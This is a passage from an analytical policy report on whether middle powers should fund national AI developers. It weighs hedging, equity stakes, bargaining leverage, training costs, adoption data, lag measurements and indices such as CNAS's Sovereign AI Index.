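Chatham House calls this approach hedging and gives the example of Japan, which uses American clouds and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging takes skilled staff and money to connect incompatible systems, and buying from American, European and Chinese companies at once can make all three sides suspicious. It also weakens over time if departments build everything around one model. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay compares changing the cloud provider behind a country's AI to changing cable companies, but says it is far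 harder. A government can check whether it really has several suppliers by moving one important service to a different model every year.

### What recipients of selective access give in return

The most capable models are not always for sale. Anthropic chose which partners got early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and reportedly offered it to Japanese banks. A bank in a country without a national developer can therefore get a frontier model early if Anthropic wants it as a partner. But neither the bank nor its government chooses the partners, and the American government removed every foreign partner at once in June.

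Partners give up some information in exchange for access. A bank's security team that uses Mythos to search the bank's software may reveal the software's weak points to Anthropic, which also learns how its model performs on real systems. This is probably a good exchange for a large bank, because the flaws exist anyway and the bank can fix them before criminals get a similar model. An intelligence service, however, would find such disclosure unacceptable.

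States have also bargained with things other than money. Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data as part of a partnership to preserve the language. Iceland gave up little, since Icelanders benefit if ChatGPT speaks their language well. But it cannot take the data back if OpenAI later changes its terms, so a small country would do better to hand over such data in stages.

The United Arab Emirates gave up more for access to advanced American computing. It accepted export controls and limits on working with Chinese companies, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Chatham House thinks the Emirates negotiated from strength, because it had money and energy that American companies wanted. But it warns that a country aligned with one power has few options if that power's priorities change. The June order made no exception for the Emirates. The agreement secured valuable chips and data centres,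 but not access to the newest models.

### Shares in a foreign developer

A state could also buy part of a leading foreign developer instead of funding a weak one at home. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic before June 2026, but Singaporeans and Qataris lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. A minority shareholder cannot make a company disobey its government. Canada is buying roughly 4.5 per cent of Cohere for C$1.6 billion, an amount that would buy well under 1 per cent of OpenAI or Anthropic.

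Shares do provide a financial hedge, because a state that owns them gets some of the money back if American developers raise their prices and their profits rise. This covers the first risk on Leicht's list quite well. It covers the last, a cut-off, very badly, because one serious enough to hurt the buyer would probably also reduce the value of its shares. The American government could also block a larger stake on national-security grounds, as European governments can with American buyers.

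### Leverage through ASML and other suppliers

Some middle powers control things that American AI companies need. ASML, the Dutch company that also owns part of Mistral, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House calls ASML a geopolitical bargaining chip and recommends that states offer such specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. It also suggests that energy may be middle powers' greatest source of leverage by 2030, since data centres need so much of it.

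Leverage of this kind works better as an offer than as a threat. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying the factories that make Nvidia's chips, those factories could keep using the machines they already have, so American developers would feel the effect over months. The United States could respond much faster by cutting off AI services, and could then impose tariffs or withhold military support. It could also stop parts from reaching ASML, whose San Diego plant makes the light sources for its most advanced machines. Taiwan has an even stronger position in chips through its manufacturer TSMC, but it could hardly threaten the United States, which it relies on for defence.

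The stronger side does not always win such a contest. China's limits on rare-earth exports helped it get a trade truce with Washington in 2025, but China can withstand retaliation far better than the Netherlands. Leicht recommends that middle powers use their bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together. A joint threat would be more credible, though Dutch companies and workers would bear most of the cost of a dispute over French or Canadian access.

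### How an unused developer can improve a bargain

A national developer can strengthen a government's position even if the government never uses its models. Suppose a government and a foreign developer are negotiating a contract that would create a gain of 100 for the two of them together. Without a deal, the developer gets nothing and the government gets *d*, the value of its next-best alternative. If they split the gain above their alternatives equally, the government receives

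*d* + (100 − *d*) / 2

With a poor alternative worth 20, the government gets 20 plus half of the remaining 80, which is 60. If a national developer raises the alternative to 60, the government gets 60 plus half of the remaining 40, which is 80. It signs the contract for the foreign model in both cases, but gets 20 more in the second. It could take the extra 20 as a lower price, reserved computing or a copy of the model installed on its own premises.

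A national model gives a government bargaining power only if the foreign company believes the government could switch to it. Mistral has limited capacity, so France could credibly threaten to move a few ministries to its models, but not the whole economy. A government can make its threat more convincing by running some real services on the national model and publishing the test results. Forcing every department to use that model would defeat the purpose, which is to get better terms on the foreign model the government prefers.

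Open-weight models may already provide most of a ministry's alternative to a negotiated contract. If the ministry can run Kimi K3 well enough to make that alternative worth 55, it gets 77.5 from the bargain, and a national developer that raises the alternative to 60 adds only 2.5 to that. The developer would be worth much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and the ministry's alternative fell back towards 20.

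The example also assumes that the foreign developer could earn nothing from its chips elsewhere. If it could earn 30 by serving other customers, the government would get 45 with the poor alternative and 65 with the good one, so the national developer would still add 20. But if the foreign developer could earn more than 40 elsewhere, it could no longer offer a deal that beat the government's good alternative, and the government would have to use the national model.

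A better alternative also gives little protection against an order like the one in June, because Lutnick was not bargaining over Anthropic's revenue. It helps most in ordinary negotiations over price and capacity, where other countries can benefit without paying for it. Belgium can threaten to switch to Mistral almost as convincingly as France can, even though French public money helped to build the company.

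## What a developer costs and what the economy gains

Belgium can use Mistral's models without paying for its own developer. How much it saves depends on how close to the frontier a Belgian developer would have to be. The leading laboratories each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A company a year behind them could manage on a small fraction of that, although its costs would rise as fast as theirs.

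### What the leaders spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

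Customers pay for nearly all of this. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so its operating loss was only $567 million. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annual rate of $105 billion in August. A national developer that tried to match them would have similar costs without similar sales, and taxpayers would have to cover most of the difference.

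Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for roughly a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Building one takes about two years. A developer that needs computing sooner can rent it, but short-term rental costs much more than a long-term contract, and a new national laboratory would start by paying short-term prices. Anthropic gave the high cost of short-term computing as the main cause of its third-quarter loss.

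Training runs have grown just as quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest public estimate of training compute, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. Mistral used 3,800 chips for Large 4. Those chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about 44 days, but they would need almost 20 years to repeat that of GPT-6 Astra.

### Why following is cheaper

Each year, frontier developers use five times as much computing for training as the year before, and a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training should therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5-fold growth Epoch AI reports.

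A developer that only wants to repeat an old result benefits from better chips too, and also from better training methods. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold cut each year. Combined with the 1.49-fold yearly gain from chips, this makes a fixed level of capability about 4.2 times cheaper to reach each year.

The leading developers have the same chips and methods, but they spend the savings on bigger models because customers want the best one. Savings on running the models also go toward more usage. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Yet Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, because usage was growing faster than unit costs were falling.

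These rates give a rough price for staying a fixed distance behind. A follower with a lag of *L* years is training a model as good as the frontier model of *L* years ago. That older model cost 3.5^*L* times less than today's frontier model, and has since become 4.2^*L* times cheaper to reproduce. The follower's share of the current frontier training cost is therefore

1 / (3.5 × 4.2)^*L*

This is about half for a lag of three months, a quarter for six months and 7 per cent for a year. But because the leader keeps advancing, the follower's own costs also grow 3.5-fold a year unless it falls further behind.

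The formula covers only the final training run, but a developer spends far more on the experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data that come before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts.

| Developer | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
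|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If a model cost $50 million to train, its developer's research computing bill was therefore probably between $220 million and $520 million. In theory, followers should need fewer experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's larger share fits that idea, but Z.ai's hardly does, and Denain and Wu stress that three companies are too few to settle the question.

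Followers also earn much less. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $72 million on staff, and had revenue of $27 million. MiniMax spent $314 million in nine months and had revenue of $53 million. Both are respected developers with a large home market, but neither covered a fifth of its costs.

### What national programmes can afford

Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025. If that spending grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with frontier training costs, it would reach about $2.6 billion in the year to mid-2027 ($216 million × 3.5²), which is a rough guide to what a serious follower will need. The table compares national budgets with the $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

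| Developer or programme | Money | How long it would last at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government's stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) | 10 days |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.1 billion | 10 days |
| Mistral's September 2026 funding round | €3 billion | One month |
| Cohere's whole planned round | Up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) | Six or seven weeks |
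| Japan's state funding | About $6.3 billion | Two months |
| Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN | More than $100 billion planned | Two and a half years |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024 | Almost four years |

Mistral's new money would cover a little over a year of research computing at $2.6 billion a year, leaving little for staff or for serving customers. Some of it was public money, since the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round with Samsung (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Canada's stake would cover about five months. Both companies have other income, and either could spend less by staying further behind the leading developers. But these are the budgets of companies six months to a year behind, and they will need new funding often.

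South Korea's contest is smaller still. Renting 1,000 older Nvidia chips at two or three dollars an hour each would cost around $20 million a year, and newer chips cost more. The industrial groups behind the teams can add their own money, but the state's contribution alone would not sustain a developer near the frontier.

Only the Gulf states have funds comparable to those of a frontier laboratory, and most of the money is not for training models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe HUMAIN's investment as a plan for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost about $84 billion at $38 billion a gigawatt. The Emirati figure includes investments abroad. Neither country has a model near the frontier, which suggests that experienced researchers are harder to obtain than buildings and chips.

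### What the money buys abroad

Epoch AI estimates that servers make up about 60 per cent of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A government outside the United States that pays for one therefore sends most of its money to Nvidia or another foreign chip company. Builders, electricity suppliers and engineers at home get much of the rest. South Korea is a partial exception, because its companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that accounts for 63 per cent of the component costs of AI chips.

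The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and to help build four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI processors. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee already has about 550,000. The gigafactories will use imported processors. European industrial users also pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones, so each training run costs more even on identical machines.

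These purchases weaken the claim that a national developer brings independence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that replaces Claude with a national model trained on Nvidia chips still depends on the United States, because Washington can restrict access to the chips as well as to Claude.

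Chips already installed would keep running after an export embargo, so a national developer gives a government time to respond. But without new chips, the developer would fall behind quickly. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a developer that had kept pace until the embargo would have a fifth of the compute needed to match the frontier after one year, and a twenty-fifth after two. It could still maintain its existing model and improve it somewhat through post-training.

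### Sharing the bill

Several countries could train a model together more cheaply than each could alone. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training, like writing, costs the same however many people use the result, so the countries should share that cost. Each country can then run a copy on its own machines. This would also avoid the problem Germany faces with Cohere, because no single host state could switch off everyone's model.

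The essay cites CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and Airbus as evidence that countries can run such projects. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the middle powers, because it includes people such as a Canadian working at OpenAI in San Francisco, who would have to be persuaded to leave.

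Computing is a bigger problem. The essay puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5 per cent, against nearly three-quarters for American companies. It suggests combining public machines such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 processors, and the planned gigafactories. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are studying how sites in different countries could train a model together while each keeps its own data. That would help with politics and privacy, but a laboratory spreading one frontier training run across Europe would have to move enormous amounts of information between sites.

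The comparison with a book leaves out how often the members would have to replace the model. A joint AI laboratory would need a new one every few months, at a rising price, and its members would have to agree each time, whereas CERN can use an accelerator for decades. The ITER fusion project, another of the essay's examples, is less encouraging, because its members signed their agreement in 2006 and do not expect to begin research operations until 2034. The essay accepts that a joint AI project would need to make decisions faster than earlier joint projects did.

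In *The Moonshot*, written in the days after the order to Anthropic, Leicht (2026) estimates that a project capable of reaching the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their security ties with Washington.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
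| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing developers, such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

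Leicht says his numbers could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude. The data centres would draw five or six gigawatts and, at Epoch AI's figure, would cost $190 billion to $228 billion. Leicht allows more because inexperienced builders would pay a premium in a crowded market. He budgets for about 3,000 staff, including around 150 senior researchers paid $5 million to $8 million a year each. The staff budget has to be high because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value, and would have to compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving their employers.

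The total may well be too low. Anthropic alone has commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments cover a longer period and include machines to serve a huge number of customers, which a public laboratory could do without at first. But spending on that scale might move the frontier a long way while the coalition was still building.

The project would cost an average of $125 billion a year. That is about half a per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, so the coalition could afford it, but it is more than 5 per cent of Canada's output alone. Leicht still thinks the project probably won't happen. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed (2026), he said that no treasury would happily borrow its share for a speculative venture with no clear customers. He expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion, which would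 put the price near $600 billion by December.

American opposition is the most serious obstacle. Leicht doubts that a government that had just restricted Fable 5 would let Nvidia sell three million chips to foreigners who wanted to build their own version. The project would also need American coding agents at first, since they already do much of the work in a frontier laboratory. Washington could withhold the chips and the agents, or offer one coalition member a good deal for leaving. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to restrict supplies of ASML's machines and other chipmaking inputs, so that Nvidia would lobby on its behalf. This threat is more likely to secure chips than models, because Nvidia already wants to sell the chips, but it would still use up most of the coalition's bargaining power on one project.

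Leicht dismisses the cheaper compromise of a company some months behind the frontier. He argues that such a company doesn't help if the United States tightly restricts frontier models and those models decide economic and military contests. If access stays open, he thinks a country should import the better model. He concedes that a follower has some uses, such as training on private data, and would encourage one if ordinary economic policy could produce it, but he does not think it justifies a great public effort.

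This argument overlooks cases between fully open and fully closed access. A ministry with a closed military network can need its own model even while its citizens use Claude freely. Followers have also reached dangerous capabilities soon after the leading developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests about five months after the order withdrawing Mythos 5. Leicht could reply that Moonshot AI learned from models it could use, and that models kept truly secret would be harder to copy. He would probably be right, but in 2026 the leading companies were still selling most of their best models to the public.

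### Using AI without inventing it

A developer brings its country salaries, taxes and, if it does well, profits. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2024 book that such gains matter less than how widely a country uses a new technology. He studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity only after firms in many industries learn to use them. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists led the world, but American firms spread machine tools and standard parts through many industries. The United States, which had far more engineers who could do that work, became the leading economy.

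A simple comparison supports Ding. If better use of AI raised Canada's output by 1 per cent, the country would gain a little over C$30 billion a year, while Cohere hopes to be valued at C$35.7 billion in total. Ottawa could therefore make a large profit on its stake and still leave the country worse off, if the stake led ministers to push firms towards a worse model.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026.

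| Country | Users (%) | Position in model development |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | State-backed Falcon models |
| Singapore | 63.4 | Mostly adapts foreign weights |
| Norway | 48.6 | No major developer |
| Ireland | 48.4 | No major developer |
| France | 47.8 | Mistral |
| Canada | 37.3 | Cohere |
| South Korea | 37.1 | Three teams in a state contest |
| United States | 31.3 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

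The United States ranked 21st in AI use, despite having the best developers. Norway and Ireland ranked well above it without training any notable models, so a country does not need its own developer for its people to use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes the leaders' high rankings to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI.

The figures cannot show whether a developer helps adoption, because the countries differ in too many other ways. The Emirates and Singapore are small, rich and highly connected, and their governments promote AI heavily. France has Mistral and ranks fifth, but Spain is close behind without a comparable company. A fairer test would compare similar countries before and after one of them gained a strong developer, but there are too few such cases.

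The measure is also crude. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices and for internet access. That adjustment matters a lot in countries where people mostly use phones. A person who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. A percentage also does not show the size of the market. In the United States, 31.3 per cent of working-age people is nearly 70 million, while the Emirates has perhaps six million users.

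Ding's argument is about productivity, and wide use does not prove that firms have become more productive. Hours saved, new products and output per worker would be better evidence, but few countries measure these in a comparable way. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in governments treating adoption as the goal.

South Korea gives a better indication of what a domestic developer adds. Its share of users rose from 30.7 to 37.1 per cent in the latest period, the largest gain among the leading countries. Microsoft reports that use of ChatGPT there had risen sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. On one demanding test, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in Japanese and 85 per cent in English. OpenAI thus removed much of the language barrier that national models were supposed to overcome. Ordinary Korean users evidently didn't have to wait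 for a domestic model, though a ministry might still want one for other reasons.

The case for adoption assumes that foreign models stay available. Singapore would suffer more from a long cut-off than a country where few people use AI, and the loss would grow as its companies reorganised their work around the models. High adoption therefore strengthens the argument for keeping a tested fallback.

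### Whether steel is a fair comparison

Supporters of industrial policy answer that a country's strengths today are a poor guide to what it could build. *Against Comparative Advantage* relies on the example of POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker that succeeded even though the World Bank had advised the country to concentrate on machinery. The World Bank's view led the US Export-Import Bank to refuse POSCO a loan. By 1985 POSCO made steel more cheaply than Japan's Nippon Steel and at a third of US Steel's cost, and in 1986 it signed a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. The World Bank admitted in 1991 that it had not expected South Korea to change its comparative advantage.

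South Korea's steel policy gave its shipyards and carmakers a supply of cheap steel. A national AI developer might likewise support other domestic companies, but the government would be paying for a very different asset.

A steel mill that costs $1 billion and lasts 20 years costs $50 million a year to own, before interest and repairs. A model that costs $1 billion to train and needs replacing after six months costs $2 billion a year. To stay the same distance from the frontier, the developer will also have to spend almost twice as much on the replacement as on the original. POSCO could survive several bad years with a good mill, but a model developer that skips two generations has little left to sell. Its chips, data and trained staff last longer, but competitors can hire the staff.

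POSCO could also buy technology from the leading steelmakers. Japanese steelmakers helped plan its first steelworks, and Japanese reparations money paid for part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their training methods, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other models. A national laboratory can learn from published research, open weights and people it hires away, but nobody will set up a frontier training process for it.

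Memory chips make a fairer comparison, because they also go out of date quickly. Samsung entered that market in 1983, years behind American and Japanese companies, with a design licensed from Micron. It lost money for much of the decade but kept investing, and by the early 1990s it led the world. So a late starter can catch up even when products age fast. But each generation lasted about three years, which gave Samsung time to finish one factory while planning the next. Samsung also had a rich parent group and could sell the same chip everywhere without translating it or adapting it to local law.

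Governments could also copy South Korea's practice in those decades of generally tying state help to export sales, which meant companies had to satisfy buyers who had no reason to do them a favour. The teams left in the current AI contest have not yet had to win many customers abroad. Canada could make each instalment to Cohere conditional on foreign sales. A contract with a foreign bank that could have chosen Claude would be better evidence of progress than one with a Canadian ministry.

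## How analysts measure importance

Analysts who compare countries usually start with how many months each country's best model trails the frontier, which is easier to observe than sales to foreign customers. Those sales would reveal a lot about a national developer's worth, but most developers do not publish them.

### Lag by country

To calculate a country's lag, an analyst finds when the frontier first reached the score of the country's best model and counts the months since, much as Raschka does for open-weight models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, from late 2025, gives a lag for every country with a model in the world's top 200. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the frontier model at the time. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) lists the results.

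| Country | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| United States | 0 |
| China | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 5.9 |
| France | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 |
| Canada | 7.8 |
| Israel | 11.6 |

China's best model was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and Israel's was AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7, according to Calcalist's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report*.

These lag figures are less precise than they look. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score rarely matches a frontier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. An analyst can measure from the release of the frontier model that scores just above the follower, which makes the lag too short, or the one that scores just below, which makes it too long. scaling01 prefers the third way, fitting smooth lines through the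 scores and comparing the lines.

All three can be applied to the scores Epoch AI published for models released up to June 2026. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, came out on 19 May and scored 153.2. The best American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3.

| Method | Comparison | China's lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model just above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4), November 2025 | 6.0 |
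| Frontier model just below | GPT-5 Pro (150.5), October 2025 | 7.4 |
| Average pace of the frontier | 8.1 points behind, at 1.3 points a month | 6.1 |

The last row is a simple version of the smooth line. The frontier rose 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.3 points a month.

The choice of method therefore changes China's estimated lag by more than a month. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3.7-Max, 150.8 to 160.4, includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.6. In Microsoft's table, less than two months separate South Korea, France, Britain and Canada, so their order could easily be due to chance.

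A country's lag also changes a great deal over time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, but the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Long gaps can appear when the frontier stands still. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, so a developer that had almost matched it by early 2024 was nearly a year behind, even though no better model was on sale. By December 2026 the gap had narrowed. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier, so China trailed by at most that much on the index he used.

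South Korea seems to have lost ground to China. Microsoft had estimated that the two countries were about half a month apart. In July 2026, China's Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Motif, the highest-scoring entrant in the Korean state contest, scored 47 in August.

A country's lag also depends on which models are credited to it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped Epoch AI's index in November 2025. Epoch AI labels the Gemini models as both American and British in one data table and as only American in another. If Microsoft had counted Gemini 3 Pro as British, Britain's lag that month would have been zero instead of nearly eight months, even though Alphabet would still have controlled the model.

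### Where the list stops

Seven countries had a model in Microsoft's top 200, but only the United States and China had one in the top 50 that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) cited in April 2026. France and Canada appear only on Microsoft's list, so a minister can cite whichever list supports their argument.

The longer list is a fair guide to which countries have a team that can build a competent model, but the shorter one is a better guide to who could replace a frontier model if the Americans withdrew it. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, uses an even shorter list, the top 40 models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It calls the result a duopoly. In July, the highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, was tenth.

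Short lists exaggerate the leaders' dominance, because one company can fill several places. Anthropic had five of the top ten places in MUFG's list, but two of its models appeared twice, with and without extended reasoning. A good French model could fall out of a top 50 because Anthropic and Google had each released several versions of theirs. Counting only each developer's best model would avoid this.

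A fixed score has the opposite problem, since more developers pass it every month. Six laboratories had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. A government could announce that its national developer had joined this group even if the developer had fallen further behind the leading models.

The type of test also affects how far apart models appear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the best models of four companies within 25 Elo points of one another when people voted on their answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of comparisons, which few users would notice. People often ask questions that any good model can answer, so voting makes the leaders look close together. Harder tests, such as AISI's simulated networks, can separate models that voters consider almost equal. A ministry should give more weight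 to the votes when buying an office assistant and to the harder tests when buying a tool for cyber defence.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines many indicators into one score for each country. The compilers choose the indicators, convert each to a common scale such as 0 to 1, give each a weight and add up the results. The best-known indices are designed to measure quite different things.

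- Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compared 36 countries on 42 indicators in its 2024 edition, including research papers, notable models, private investment and new laws. Users can change the weights.
- The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation, and it asks how well an economy could absorb AI.
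- The OECD.AI Index looks at how far governments have put the OECD's principles on AI into practice.
- The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), now in its eighth edition, rates governments rather than companies.

Only the Stanford tool gives much weight to whether a country has a foundation-model developer. The first edition of the IMF's index ranked Singapore first and Denmark slightly above the United States. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of preparedness, but it doesn't help identify which countries could supply a frontier model.

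The weights can decide the ranking. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on models and 0.3 on adoption, while country B scores 0.4 and 0.7.

| Weight on models | Weight on adoption | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Country A leads whenever models count for more than 44 per cent of the total. Among real countries, the United States ranks first in models but came 21st in Microsoft's adoption figures for early 2026, and Singapore is close to the reverse.

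Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the compilers combine the scores. With an ordinary average, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises imbalance. It gives A 0.52 and B 0.53, so B moves ahead. A geometric mean makes more sense where a country needs both ingredients, such as chips and the engineers to use them.

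Rescaling can also lower a country's score even when nothing in the country has changed. If the leader has 40 notable models and France has 20, France gets 0.5 on a scale where having no models scores 0 and the leader scores 1. If the leader then doubles its total, France drops to 0.25 with the same 20 models.

Analysts must also decide whether to adjust for population. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, according to Stanford HAI. The total matters more for building models, because a frontier laboratory needs a large number of specialists in one place. The number per head is probably a better guide to how easily an ordinary firm can hire someone who understands AI.

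A high overall rank in an AI index is poor evidence that a country has a useful developer. Chatham House reproduces the ranks from the 2024 Global AI Index, in which Tortoise, a British media company, compared the AI capacity of 83 countries. Singapore came third, ahead of Britain (4th), South Korea (6th) and Israel (9th). A year later, those three countries each had a model in Microsoft's top 200, but Singapore did not. The separate scores that make up the total are more useful, because a government can use them to see whether it is short of chips, skills or investment.

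### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS took a different approach and counted government projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published in April, covers the whole world except the United States and China. A project has to pass three tests:

- The government must support it with something material, such as money, land or computing time, under a documented agreement. A minister's praise is not enough.
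- It must have a stated national purpose, such as security, economic strength or protecting a language.
- It must involve real AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the state must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or dataset.

CNAS's count of sovereign AI projects excludes ordinary purchases of commercial AI services and anything that began before December 2022. The count rose from 139 projects in the first edition to 184 by August, in 67 countries and the EU, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026). Of the 184, 59 per cent are infrastructure projects, 32 per cent are models and 9 per cent are data.

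Commentators quote CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* most often for its finding on foreign partners. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

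That rise may not mean much. CNAS defines a partner as anyone whose technology the project critically depends on, including chipmakers and the developers of base models. Yet it lists only Korean partners for SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the models in the Korean contest, even though the technical details in the same entry show that the company trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. If CNAS counts that project as having no foreign partner, the 37 per cent includes at least one project that depended on American hardware.

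CNAS also tracks which foreign models governments build on. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 projects with a named base model, or 56 per cent. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's authors, puts Llama's share in the first edition at about 40 per cent, because it counts each base separately when a project uses several. The post also finds that governments had announced no new projects based on Mistral's models since February 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen had gained one every quarter that year. Based on these very small numbers, Mistral's influence through open weights seems to have stopped growing by the end of 2025.

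The index is a good record of what governments are trying to do, but a project count is a poor measure of importance. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud and a $4.2 million computing centre at the University of Cape Town each count as one project. Adding up budgets would not solve this, because CNAS's totals mix money governments have spent with money they have only promised. The index also omits private developers without state support, however good their models are.

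CNAS concludes that sovereign AI means "managing rather than eliminating dependencies", since no country controls everything a frontier model needs. The evidence supports this conclusion well. CNAS also recommends that the United States become the preferred partner for sovereign projects by making access to its technology more predictable. This is advice for the American government on how to keep its customers. Whether those customers should accept depends on their alternatives, which the index does not record.

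### Two formal models

The economic model by Singh and Sengupta, whose formula for control over models appeared earlier, goes on to calculate how much a country should spend on sovereignty and how open it should be. Singh and Sengupta define sovereignty, *S*, as a weighted sum of a country's control over data, computing, models and norms, where norms means how well AI reflects local languages and values. Openness, *O*, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign clouds, research and open models. The government chooses its spending and its openness to maximise

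*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − *λpO*

The first term is the value of sovereignty, and *α* is the weight the government puts on it. The second is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases, with *g* and *k* setting its size and shape. The third is the cost of exposure to foreign pressure, where *p* is the cost of each extra unit of openness and *λ* is how much the government minds the risk. Setting the gain from a little more openness equal to its cost gives the best level:

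*O*\* = (1 − *α*) *g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

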